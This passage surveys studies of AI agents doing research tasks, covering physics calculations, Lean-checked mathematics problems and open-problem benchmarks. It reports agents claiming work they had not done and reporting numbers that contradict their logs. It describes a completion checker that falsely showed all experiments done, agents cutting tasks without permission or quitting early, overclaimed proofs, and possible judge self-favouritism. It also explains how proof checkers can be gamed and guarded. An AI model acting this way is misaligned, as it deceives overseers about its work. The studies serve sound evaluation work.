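The team also repeated the TabPFN question with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent spent all its model credits in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it came to writing. It found a real dataset in which the new data differed from the old, which was an improvement on artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. This assessment is the team's, not Nguyen's. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, though a harness designed for research might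 have prevented some of them, for example by forcing the agent to restart after several bad reviews.

The agents also had to submit a paper whatever their results. A researcher with no good result after six days can keep working or drop the project, while the agent could only write up what it had. This requirement may explain the weak negative paper, but not why the agent stopped looking for alternatives on the first day.

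The study has no human comparison. Nobody gave a capable outside researcher the same question and six days, and the original authors took months. The agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but a person might not have done better in the same time.

### Fifteen directions that nobody had followed

Experts need days to grade a paper after it is written. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to set grading conditions beforehand, so that a language model could check them. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, none had been published, and they believed each would deserve publication if done well.

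Some directions set a target. One is to find a better way for an automated instrument to choose its next measurement. The strongest outcome is a method that matches the better accuracy of two existing methods with at most half as many measurements, on at least four of five test functions. About half the directions are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. For these, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

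The scientists described each direction in two or three sentences and listed their criteria. A Claude model expanded each description and its criteria into a detailed task and two rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections. Unlike rubrics taken from papers, these don't depend on one published method being right. Lee and colleagues also stated every condition in the agent's instructions, so no agent failed because of an unstated requirement.

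Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. Agents had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team relaunched it up to five times so it could check and continue its work.

### Three gates

A submission has to pass three gates. *Integrity* requires that the paper is truthful about the work, for example that its numbers match the logs. *Completeness* requires all the files and records that the task asks for. *Sufficiency* requires that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. For gate *k*, the share of conditions that submission *S* meets is

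$$p_k(S) = \frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{n \in N_k} \mathbb{1}[g_n \in P_n]$$

$N_k$ is the set of conditions for gate $k$, $g_n$ is the judge's answer on condition *n*, and $P_n$ is the set of answers that count as a pass. The term in the sum is 1 if the answer is a pass and 0 otherwise. A submission passes the gate under strict grading only if $p_k = 1$, and under the more lenient grading if $p_k \geq 0.9$. The main reported figure is the share of submissions that pass all three gates under strict grading.

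Nine agents attempted all 15 directions, and none of the 135 submissions passed. Only 21 passed integrity, and none passed sufficiency. GPT-6-Astra passed integrity on 11 of its 15 papers and wrote the only complete submission. The table shows how much lenient grading changes these results, in number of papers out of 15.

| Agent's model | Integrity conditions met | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
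|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four others | 54.4–64.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with the lenient grading, at most eight of the 135 papers can have passed all three gates: four by GPT-6-Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

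### What a zero means under an all-conditions rule

Requiring a paper to meet every condition produces low scores even for fairly good work. A paper with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 conditions would meet them all only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The rule is even stricter because a condition counts as met only if it gets the highest rating. A paper that narrowly misses one condition gets the same grade as one that fails most of them.

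Many of the failures also had little to do with scientific results. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. Requirements such as a dated plan written before the final experiments make a study easier to trust, but a paper can be good without them. Still, the agents had the list of requirements and no deadline, so omitting items was a failure to do what the scientist asked.

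Nobody knows whether the targets can be met, because nobody has done the research yet. There may be no method that needs only half the measurements, for example, in which case even the best possible agent would fail. Impossible targets can't explain all the failures, though, because only 83 of the submissions missed a scientific target, and the other 52 failed for other reasons. Inadequate analysis or explanation affected 104 submissions.

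The integrity failures are the most worrying, although the most common one, a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), can be an honest mistake. Numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. The six agents that never passed the integrity gate claimed work they hadn't done in 61 of their 90 papers, and the other three did so in 7 of their 45. GPT-6-Astra did so once.

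Claude Opus 4.8 falsely claimed to have completed work in 9 of its 15 papers here, but Kirgis and colleagues found it scrupulous. Their main agent was explicitly instructed to double-check its helpers, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that a rubric written for each study catches discrepancies that people miss when reading long logs.

### A judge that is also a contestant

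GPT-6-Astra graded every submission, including its own, four times. A condition counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess anonymous papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved its aim. The study describes these points as criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with all of them. The scientists also explained why the papers fell short of their own work in quality and impact. The rubrics covered 75 per cent of those points, and the judge agreed with 64 per cent of those covered. One scientist's complaint, that the papers "do not tell a story", would be hard to turn into a rubric item.

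The scientists didn't see any papers by GPT-6-Astra, so this check can't show whether GPT-6-Astra favours its own work when it acts as the judge. The team chose it over Claude Opus 5.5 because its grades were more consistent. It gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5 per cent of 52 submissions, compared with 57.7 per cent for Claude. But a judge can be consistent and still favour its own work, so scores from the Claude judge for all nine agents would help to show whether GPT-6-Astra's lead is real. Any such bias is less of a threat to the main result, because GPT-6-Astra failed all of its own work.

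### Checking too little and stopping too soon

The team also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for completion against the schedule rather than the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews, although four planned experiments had never run.

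In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, saw that its method missed the target and did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. It had made substantial attempts to improve the method, but then made the failure the focus of its paper. The TabPFN agent did something similar. Reporting a failure honestly is good practice, and Lee and colleagues object only to the decision to stop, since the agent had no deadline.

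In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

More time didn't seem to help. When the same agent spent longer on one direction than on another, it didn't meet a larger share of the conditions. Harder directions may take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time, but Kirgis and colleagues expected that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

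### Fifty physics calculations

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because each applies known techniques to a new case. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. All but one have answers that consist of one or more numbers, which are hard to guess and can be checked by a program.

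Many of the problems modify a published calculation. One problem is to find the Page time of a particular black hole in four dimensions, which is roughly when its radiation starts to carry information back out. An earlier paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions. A physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem, even with the original calculation at hand.

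The agents received the problem with no hints. The table gives the number solved out of 50, with and without web search.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6-Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116. Each agent tried each problem once under each condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. The gap between the top two agents and the rest is too large for that. Weaker agents sometimes made mistakes that an expert would spot at once. For example, on the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them.

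Removing web search made little difference, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The unpublished answers could be reached with published methods, so the test shows that agents can apply known methods accurately to new cases.

Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the team can't rule out that a few answers leaked. But a few leaks seem unlikely to explain 49 correct answers out of 50.

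### When the human answer is wrong

At first, GPT-6-Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues took these back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the agent's answer was right in every case.

Errors like these limit what a test can measure. If 5 of 50 reference answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90 per cent, and the test can't distinguish it from one that makes five mistakes. The problem grows as agents improve, because wrong reference answers will account for more of the remaining disagreements. Such errors may partly explain why scores are lower on some other physics tests, and Chandra and colleagues cite recent work that found faulty grading in those tests.

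Rechecking only the answers that a strong agent disputes would introduce a small bias in its favour, since mistakes shared by the agent and the expert would go unnoticed. Two solvers rarely reach the same wrong long numerical answer by accident, but they might both copy a faulty formula from the same paper. Having a second expert solve a random sample of the problems would show how common such shared mistakes are.

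### A defined calculation and an open question

GPT-6-Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 of 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, but none of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* was acceptable. Part of this gap comes from the grading. *TheoPhysEval* grades only the final answer, so a correct number with messy working gets full marks, while a paper in *Into the Unknown* can fail because of a missing log. The four papers that met at least 90 per cent of the sufficiency conditions are a fairer comparison with the 49 correct answers, but the gap is still wide.

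The tasks differ in how much someone has already decided. "How warm will the dough be if the flour is at 5 degrees and the water at 40?" has one answer once the baker gives the quantities, and a standard way to find it. "Why do loaves rise less in winter?" leaves open what to measure, how many loaves to bake, and when to stop testing the flour and check the oven. Chandra and colleagues make the same point about physics, where a physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. The problems in their paper begin after all three of these steps are done.

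The agents in the other two studies were given a question, so choosing one can't be the whole difficulty. They lacked a reliable sign that something had gone wrong. A calculation often provides one, such as when two methods give different numbers or a solution breaks a known law. But an experiment that is too small runs smoothly and produces a result that looks like any other. The TabPFN agent caught a statistical error that seemed to reverse its finding, but it missed that six failed signals couldn't support a claim about all possible signals.

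Chandra and colleagues add two observations from experience, which they say they can't quantify. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is still interesting, but current agents are not good at this. Agents that have to suggest new problems also tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull.

The one problem that no agent solved was the least well defined. Agents had to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The intended equation uses fractional derivatives and depends on the curve's earlier values, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues admit that this may seem unfair, but argue that physicists sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions in the same way. They would have accepted any equation that fitted well. In a separate chat that didn't count towards its score,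 GPT-6-Astra guessed that the equation needed both fractional derivatives and the curve's earlier values, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the right numbers.

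## Rediscovering recently solved mathematics problems

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested rediscovery with computer-checked proofs in Lean, whereas AInstein had relied on an LLM judge. An agent gets credit only if two separate checking programs accept its proof, which need not resemble the published one.

The best of seven agents solved only 7 of 40 recently solved problems without web access. With access, it solved 27, mostly by finding the published solutions.

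### From 12,151 records to 50 test problems

Yao and colleagues first collected 12,151 records of research problems from 62 sources, including workshop lists and a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. About 93 per cent are in mathematics. Some problems appear more than once because the team didn't merge duplicates from different sources. They also didn't check whether each problem is still open. About half the records are labelled "open" by their source, and 46 per cent are labelled "unassessed".

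The team checked the 200 mathematics problems in their benchmark. Of these, 90 were still open, and 110 were public questions that somebody solved between January and September 2026. For 85 of the 110, the team either ran a complete Lean proof or recomputed an exact certificate (a finite object, such as a counterexample, that settles the question). Another 21 solutions had outside confirmation, and four still needed checking.

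It is hard to be sure that a problem was open, because an old solution may have been forgotten. Yao and colleagues dropped one problem after finding its answer in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI system solving Erdős problem 397, which turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

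For the tests of agents, the team chose 50 problems with especially reliable statements and solutions, 40 solved and 10 open.

### Turning a question into a Lean statement

Erdős problem 152, one of the 40, is about *Sidon sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For example, the set {1, 2, 5} gives the sums 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, including each number added to itself. The sum 10 is isolated because neither 9 nor 11 is a sum, while every other sum has a neighbour. The problem asks whether the number of isolated sums must grow without limit as Sidon sets get larger.

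The Lean version, on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152* page, first defines *f*(*n*) as the smallest number of isolated sums that a Sidon set of *n* numbers can have. In the form that OpenFrontiers uses for yes-or-no questions, the problem becomes

$$\text{answer} \leftrightarrow \left(\lim_{n\to\infty} f(n) = \infty\right)$$

The double arrow means the two sides are either both true or both false. The agent has to replace "answer" with True or False and prove the whole line. A guess would be right half the time, so a correct answer gets no credit without a proof.

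Of the 200 statements, 93 came unchanged from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. The team adapted 47 more and wrote 60 themselves. Two AI reviewers examined each statement. One compared it with the original source, and the other looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. They noted minor problems in 61 of the final statements and no serious problems in any. Lean's automatic proof tools could not prove or refute any of the 200, which suggests that few are trivial by accident.

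### What a proof checker can and cannot guarantee

Lean's *kernel* is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. An agent could still try to cheat, for instance by assuming the conclusion or by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Comparator, one of the two checkers in OpenFrontiers, guards against this. It compiles the agent's file in isolation, requires the statement and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A proof that passes almost certainly proves the statement.

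But the checker can't tell whether the statement says what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the DeepMind collection, includes a simple example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + 3*x*, and wrote:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The original definition requires the coefficient of *x* to the power *i* to be odd for every *i*. But in Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*. For 1 + 3*x*, the coefficients of *x*², *x*³ and so on are all 0, which is even. No polynomial fits the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials is automatically true, and an agent could prove it without any real mathematics. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the highest power that appears in the polynomial.

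Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements in the collection. In almost half, the Lean version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In others, the source itself was unclear. Erdős problem 125 concerns a set's "density", a word with several technical meanings. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent settled the problem for one meaning, which revealed the ambiguity. Once the statement was corrected, the agent settled the intended version too.

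Faulty statements can make a test harder as well as easier. An audit of 100 solved or supporting statements from the collection found that 14 didn't match their source. Three were weaker than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original. Impossible statements are unlikely to explain the low scores in OpenFrontiers, because each of the 40 solved problems has either a Lean proof or an exact certificate.

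### Keeping the solutions away from the agents

To control contamination through search, Yao and colleagues tested each agent under three conditions:

- *Closed-book.* The agent can't search at all. This is the main test.
- *Frozen retrieval.* The agent can search papers, Wikipedia and mathematics forums, but only as they stood before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest of the solutions.
- *Live web.* The agent can search today's web, solutions included.

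For the baker's question, these would be an empty room, a library from before her page came out, and the same library today.

A frozen library is hard to build because search engines index the current text of a page. The team checked every search result against the version of the page that was public before the cutoff. They also gave each problem a neutral label and removed hints from its file. At least 35 of the original files recorded the answer.

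None of this removes what a model learned in training, so the team also report a "clean" count for each model. This count excludes problems whose solutions were public by the model's training cutoff, and problems for which a model from the same developer supplied the key mathematics. The second exclusion is needed because a later OpenAI model, for example, may have trained on an earlier OpenAI model's proof before anyone published it.

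### How many problems the agents solved

Each agent attempted each problem once under each condition, with a limit of three hours. In one set of runs, the agent could stop early. In another, the team resumed any agent that stopped early without a valid proof, told it how much time was left and suggested things to try. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 40.

| Agent's model | Closed-book | Closed-book, made to continue | Live web | Live web, made to continue |
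|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Differences of one or two problems could easily be chance. GLM-5.3, for example, did worse when the team made it continue.

The frozen library didn't help. Over all the runs, the agents solved 25 problems with it and 28 without it. This makes sense if they failed because they lacked the new idea, which wasn't in the library.

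Those 53 successes involved only eight different problems, and 44 of the successes were on just three of them. People had solved all three with short constructions, and they were the only problems among the 40 that the team rated moderately important. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, and they solved it only once.

With access to the live web, the agents succeeded 181 times, and in 167 of those cases the agent had opened a known solution. Yao and colleagues therefore treat these scores as a measure of how easy the solutions are to find. No agent solved all 40 problems, though 34 have a public Lean proof. An agent that finds a proof must still fit it to the exact statement in the test.

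### One model's "all" and "clean" counts

GPT-6.1-sol solved 7 of the 40 problems (17.5 per cent) closed-book when made to continue. OpenAI models had supplied the key mathematics for 21 of the 40, and 4 of the other 19 had public solutions by the model's cutoff at the end of June. Excluding both groups leaves 15 problems, of which GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 (27 per cent).

If the model had been reproducing memorized solutions, it should have done better on the 25 excluded problems, but it solved only 3 of them (12 per cent). This is weak evidence against contamination because the two groups differ in difficulty. The three moderately important problems that the agents solved most often are all in the clean group, since people solved them in September.

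With access to the live web, GPT-6.1-sol solved 12 of its 15 clean problems. A problem is "clean" if the model is unlikely to have seen the solution in training, but the agent could still look it up online.

Strict exclusion can also leave too few problems to measure performance well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no published training cutoff, so the team used its release date, 10 September, instead. Only five problems remained, and the model solved one.

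### The case of Erdős problem 152

The Google DeepMind agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe proved that the number of isolated sums must grow without limit. Its Lean proof has been public since 3 April 2026. In OpenFrontiers, the agents failed all 28 attempts at the problem without the live web. With the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

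The proof appeared before the cutoff the study uses for each of the seven models, so some of them may have seen it in training, but none reproduced it closed-book. The exclusion rule is still sensible, but a model that has seen a proof evidently may not be able to reproduce it.

The DeepMind agent also had far more resources. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran ten copies of a language model in parallel on each problem. The copies shared partial proofs and could use AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover, to fill in missing steps. This system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problem statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

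The team then tried a much simpler agent on those nine problems. In this agent, a language model writes Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. It solved all nine, but it had 100 attempts at each problem and up to 48 hours per attempt. The team also ran the agent with smaller models, giving each 100 attempts and 24 hours, and these models solved none. More attempts seem to help only when the model is strong enough.

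### Agents that stopped early

Some agents barely tried when they were allowed to stop early. In the closed-book test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after about 20 seconds of its three hours and left a Lean file in only 3 of 50 attempts. GPT-6.1-sol typically stopped after three minutes. An agent that recognises a famous conjecture may reasonably conclude that it won't solve it, but trying carried no penalty. When made to continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0 to 4 solved problems and GPT-6.1-sol from 2 to 7.

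After receiving the extra messages, GPT-6.1-sol usually worked until the time ran out, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly kept replying that no progress was possible. The team ended 41 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 50 closed-book attempts after it sent many replies in a row without using tools, so its score of 4 is still a poor guide to what it could do in three hours of work.

The agents in *Into the Unknown* and in the shadow evaluations also stopped early, but more effort might not have improved their papers. Here the checker accepts only proofs, so an agent can keep trying without lowering the standard.

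Persistence isn't enough, though. Qwen3.8-27B usually worked for the full three hours without being told to, and solved nothing closed-book.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had evidently run into the same problem. They instruct the agent not to give up easily, and they mention George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

### Why low scores don't mean that AI can't solve these problems

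Published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems, including 27 of the 40 in the test. AI systems had therefore solved about two-thirds of the problems on which the best closed-book agent scored 17.5 per cent. The low scores apply to these seven models, with one attempt per problem and a three-hour limit.

Three hours is very little time for problems like these. In their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models up to 72 hours and $300 for each of 68 open conjectures, most of them from Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, which is not among the models in OpenFrontiers, solved two of them, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Each of its successes took at least about five hours. Two of the problems it solved are also among the 40 in OpenFrontiers, and its fastest solutions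 to those took 27 and 41 hours.

The agents also had to write their proofs in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of time turning it into code, especially if the argument relies on standard results that aren't yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores on their own test may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. OpenFrontiers records proofs in ordinary language separately and doesn't count them.

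The list of 27 AI solutions leaves out failures, because a problem is added only after someone has solved it, so it also can't be read as a success rate. A system can produce important proofs and still fail on most of the problems it tries. When testers counted every attempt, success rates were low even for strong agents with large budgets: 9 of 353 for the DeepMind agent and 2 of 68 for GPT-6 Astra.

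### Other ways to keep answers out

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the problem of published solutions by using only open conjectures. Their agents had no internet access but could consult an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. As in *Into the Unknown*, using open problems makes a failure hard to interpret. With a solved problem, testers at least know that a solution exists and roughly how long it is.

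Problems classified as open also don't always stay that way. Of 100 open problems that the Formal Conjectures team set aside for testing, 17 have since been reclassified as solved, three of them because an older solution turned up. In OpenFrontiers, three live-web submissions for problems from the open group passed both checkers. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without a published solution, so someone had apparently solved at least one of these problems in the meantime.

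A third source is problems with unpublished solutions, which the shadow evaluations and *TheoPhysEval* also used. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematical example, the First Proof project. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of the problems. Such problems are scarce, and the referees have to repeat their work for every new system.

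Testers can also disguise a known problem so the model won't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with episodes from the history of science. A language model had to say which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent of the time with the names replaced; guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper infers that the model was recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

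The details make this less clear. Two of the five episodes were invented, so the model can't have read about them, yet its accuracy on these also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, when the names were replaced. Replacing them may have removed information that helped it to reason. On the episode about Einstein and Lorentz, it was right every time even with the names replaced, so it may have recognised the story anyway.

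The most thorough method is to train a model only on old texts and test whether it can make discoveries that came later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several such models. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1930. The paper adds that telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge.

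Models trained only on old text still need checking, because a modern introduction or a misdated book can slip into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events. If the model can correctly describe an event from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

These models are small, and English texts from before 1930 contain far less mathematics than current models are trained on. Those texts also contain no Lean, so a model like Talkie would have to learn to write formal proofs before it could take a test like OpenFrontiers, and its developers would have to teach it without giving it any modern mathematics.

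## Open problems that AI systems have solved

Most agents failed on the recently solved problems in OpenFrontiers, yet AI systems had supplied the key mathematics for about two-thirds of those problems. These solutions are also evidence about automated research, and the strength of that evidence depends on who posed the question, who chose the approach, and how people established that the answer was correct and new.

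Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao gave several reasons for caution. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose what the work cost or how much mathematicians helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Testers can address the unreported failures by choosing a list of open problems in advance and reporting every attempt.

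### 82 open problems from the literature

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew candidate questions for *OpenProblemBench* from a system that extracts information from papers. They then read the source papers and later work to see whether anyone had answered them. They kept 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, choosing ones whose proposed solutions would be fairly easy to check. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The newest comes from a paper first posted in 2025.

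The team found no complete existing solution to any of the 82 problems, but acknowledges that its search may have missed some. One of its comparisons suggests that it missed few. An LLM judge accepted five of Qwen3.8-Max's solutions when the model could search the web and five when it couldn't, whereas in OpenFrontiers, web access raised scores sharply because agents found published solutions.

In the main test, seven models had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. There was no answer key, and solutions didn't have to be in Lean, so four language models judged each one. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

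| Model that wrote the solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi-K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, accepted 22 solutions by the two OpenAI models and 8 by the other five models. The other three judges accepted 14 to 19 from OpenAI's models and 22 to 26 from the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour its own developer's work, since it accepted the most solutions from OpenAI's models and the fewest from the others, a pattern that strictness alone can't explain. All four judges ranked GPT-6-Astra first, so its lead doesn't depend on this possible bias.

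For ten problems, all four judges accepted the same solution. These are the best candidates for real discoveries, but no outside expert has confirmed them, and the judges may all miss the same errors. Kimi-K3 made a similar mistake on a counting problem when it wrote one program to find the answer and another to check it. Their results agreed because both programs used the same wrong convention.

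Nine of the ten problems are in physics. Li and colleagues explain that the mathematics problems are mostly broad, long-standing conjectures, while many of the physics problems involve extending a particular construction. A problem can be open because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it or because few people have tried.

AI can solve some problems that fail this test. One is a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which is on the list but not among the ten. It implies that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't get the answer by reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer would. In early November, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof came on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About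 Quantum Speedups* (2026).

### A problem that began with ice

One of the ten problems goes back to the chemist Linus Pauling's work on the structure of ice. There are *n* points, each joined by lines to *d* others, where *d* is even. The problem is to count the ways to put an arrow on every line so that each point has as many arrows coming in as going out.

Pauling's estimate treats the points as independent. There are *nd*/2 lines, so there are $2^{nd/2}$ ways to place the arrows. If each arrow's direction is random, the chance that a given point is balanced is $\binom{d}{d/2}/2^d$. The estimated number of balanced arrangements is therefore

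$$N \approx 2^{nd/2}\left(\frac{\binom{d}{d/2}}{2^d}\right)^{n}$$

With four lines at each point, the estimate is $1.5^n$. The exact answer for a large square grid is about $1.54^n$. The estimate is slightly low because neighbouring points share a line, so they aren't independent.

The open question was whether the error, measured as the difference in (log *N*)/*n*, vanishes as *d* grows, regardless of the number of points. GPT-6-Astra gave a bound on the error that shrinks roughly like $(\log d/d)^{1/3}$ and doesn't depend on *n*. Qwen3.8-Max's proof works only if the number of points isn't too large compared with *d*. Kimi-K3 studied one family of arrangements and left a step unproved.

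Li and colleagues found that the weaker models often proved something useful but not the general case, and that some then overstated what they had shown. Depending on the judge, Kimi-K3 overclaimed in 40 to 73 per cent of its submissions, while GPT-6-Astra did so in at most 10 per cent of those on which the judge reached a verdict.

### 492 conjectures about whole numbers

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids LLM judges by requiring a Lean proof. Its questions come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors also post conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 of these conjectures and used a Gemini model to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous and suited to automated proof. A Gemini-based agent translated the 500 into Lean, and *OEIS Open* uses 492 of them. An agent can solve each one by proving or disproving it.

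One conjecture from 2025 is that when the squares of 1 to *n* are divided by *n*, the remainders add up to at most (*n*² − 1)/2, rounded down. For *n* = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, and the limit is 24.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proved it by comparing these remainders with those of the negative squares, −1, −4, −9 and so on. For *n* = 7, the remainders of the negative squares are 6, 3, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 0, which add up to 28. The remainders of a square and its negative add up to either *n* or 0, so the two totals together are at most *n*(*n* − 1). If the first total is never larger than the second, it is at most half of *n*(*n* − 1), which is within the limit. Proving that the first total is never larger was the hard part, and it required some fairly advanced number theory. The run cost $86.

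The same model disproved another conjecture, this one about the sequence 2*ᵏ* − *k*. The conjecture says that the number of terms you need to get every possible remainder on division by *n* is always below a limit that depends on the *n*th prime. It fails for *n* = 550,172, where the limit is at most 17,135,926 and you need at least 17,135,927 terms.

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30 per cent) with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. The more elaborate DeepMind system, which used a slightly older model, had settled 44. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 per cent of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200. As in OpenFrontiers, access to an offline library of papers made no difference. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

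Adamczewski reports that Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 each on average, excluding the cost of failed attempts. If the 345 failed attempts used their full budgets, each solved conjecture cost about $127 in total, which is still cheap.

The 30 per cent figure does not apply to open problems in general. One contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures, and 47 per cent involve sequences for which the database lists no references or links. When Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, the best model solved two on its first attempt. Some of the Lean statements may also be faulty. A second checker rejected Claude's proofs of five conjectures because of a defect in the statements and accepted two others, for a total of 144.

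### 372 results in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.

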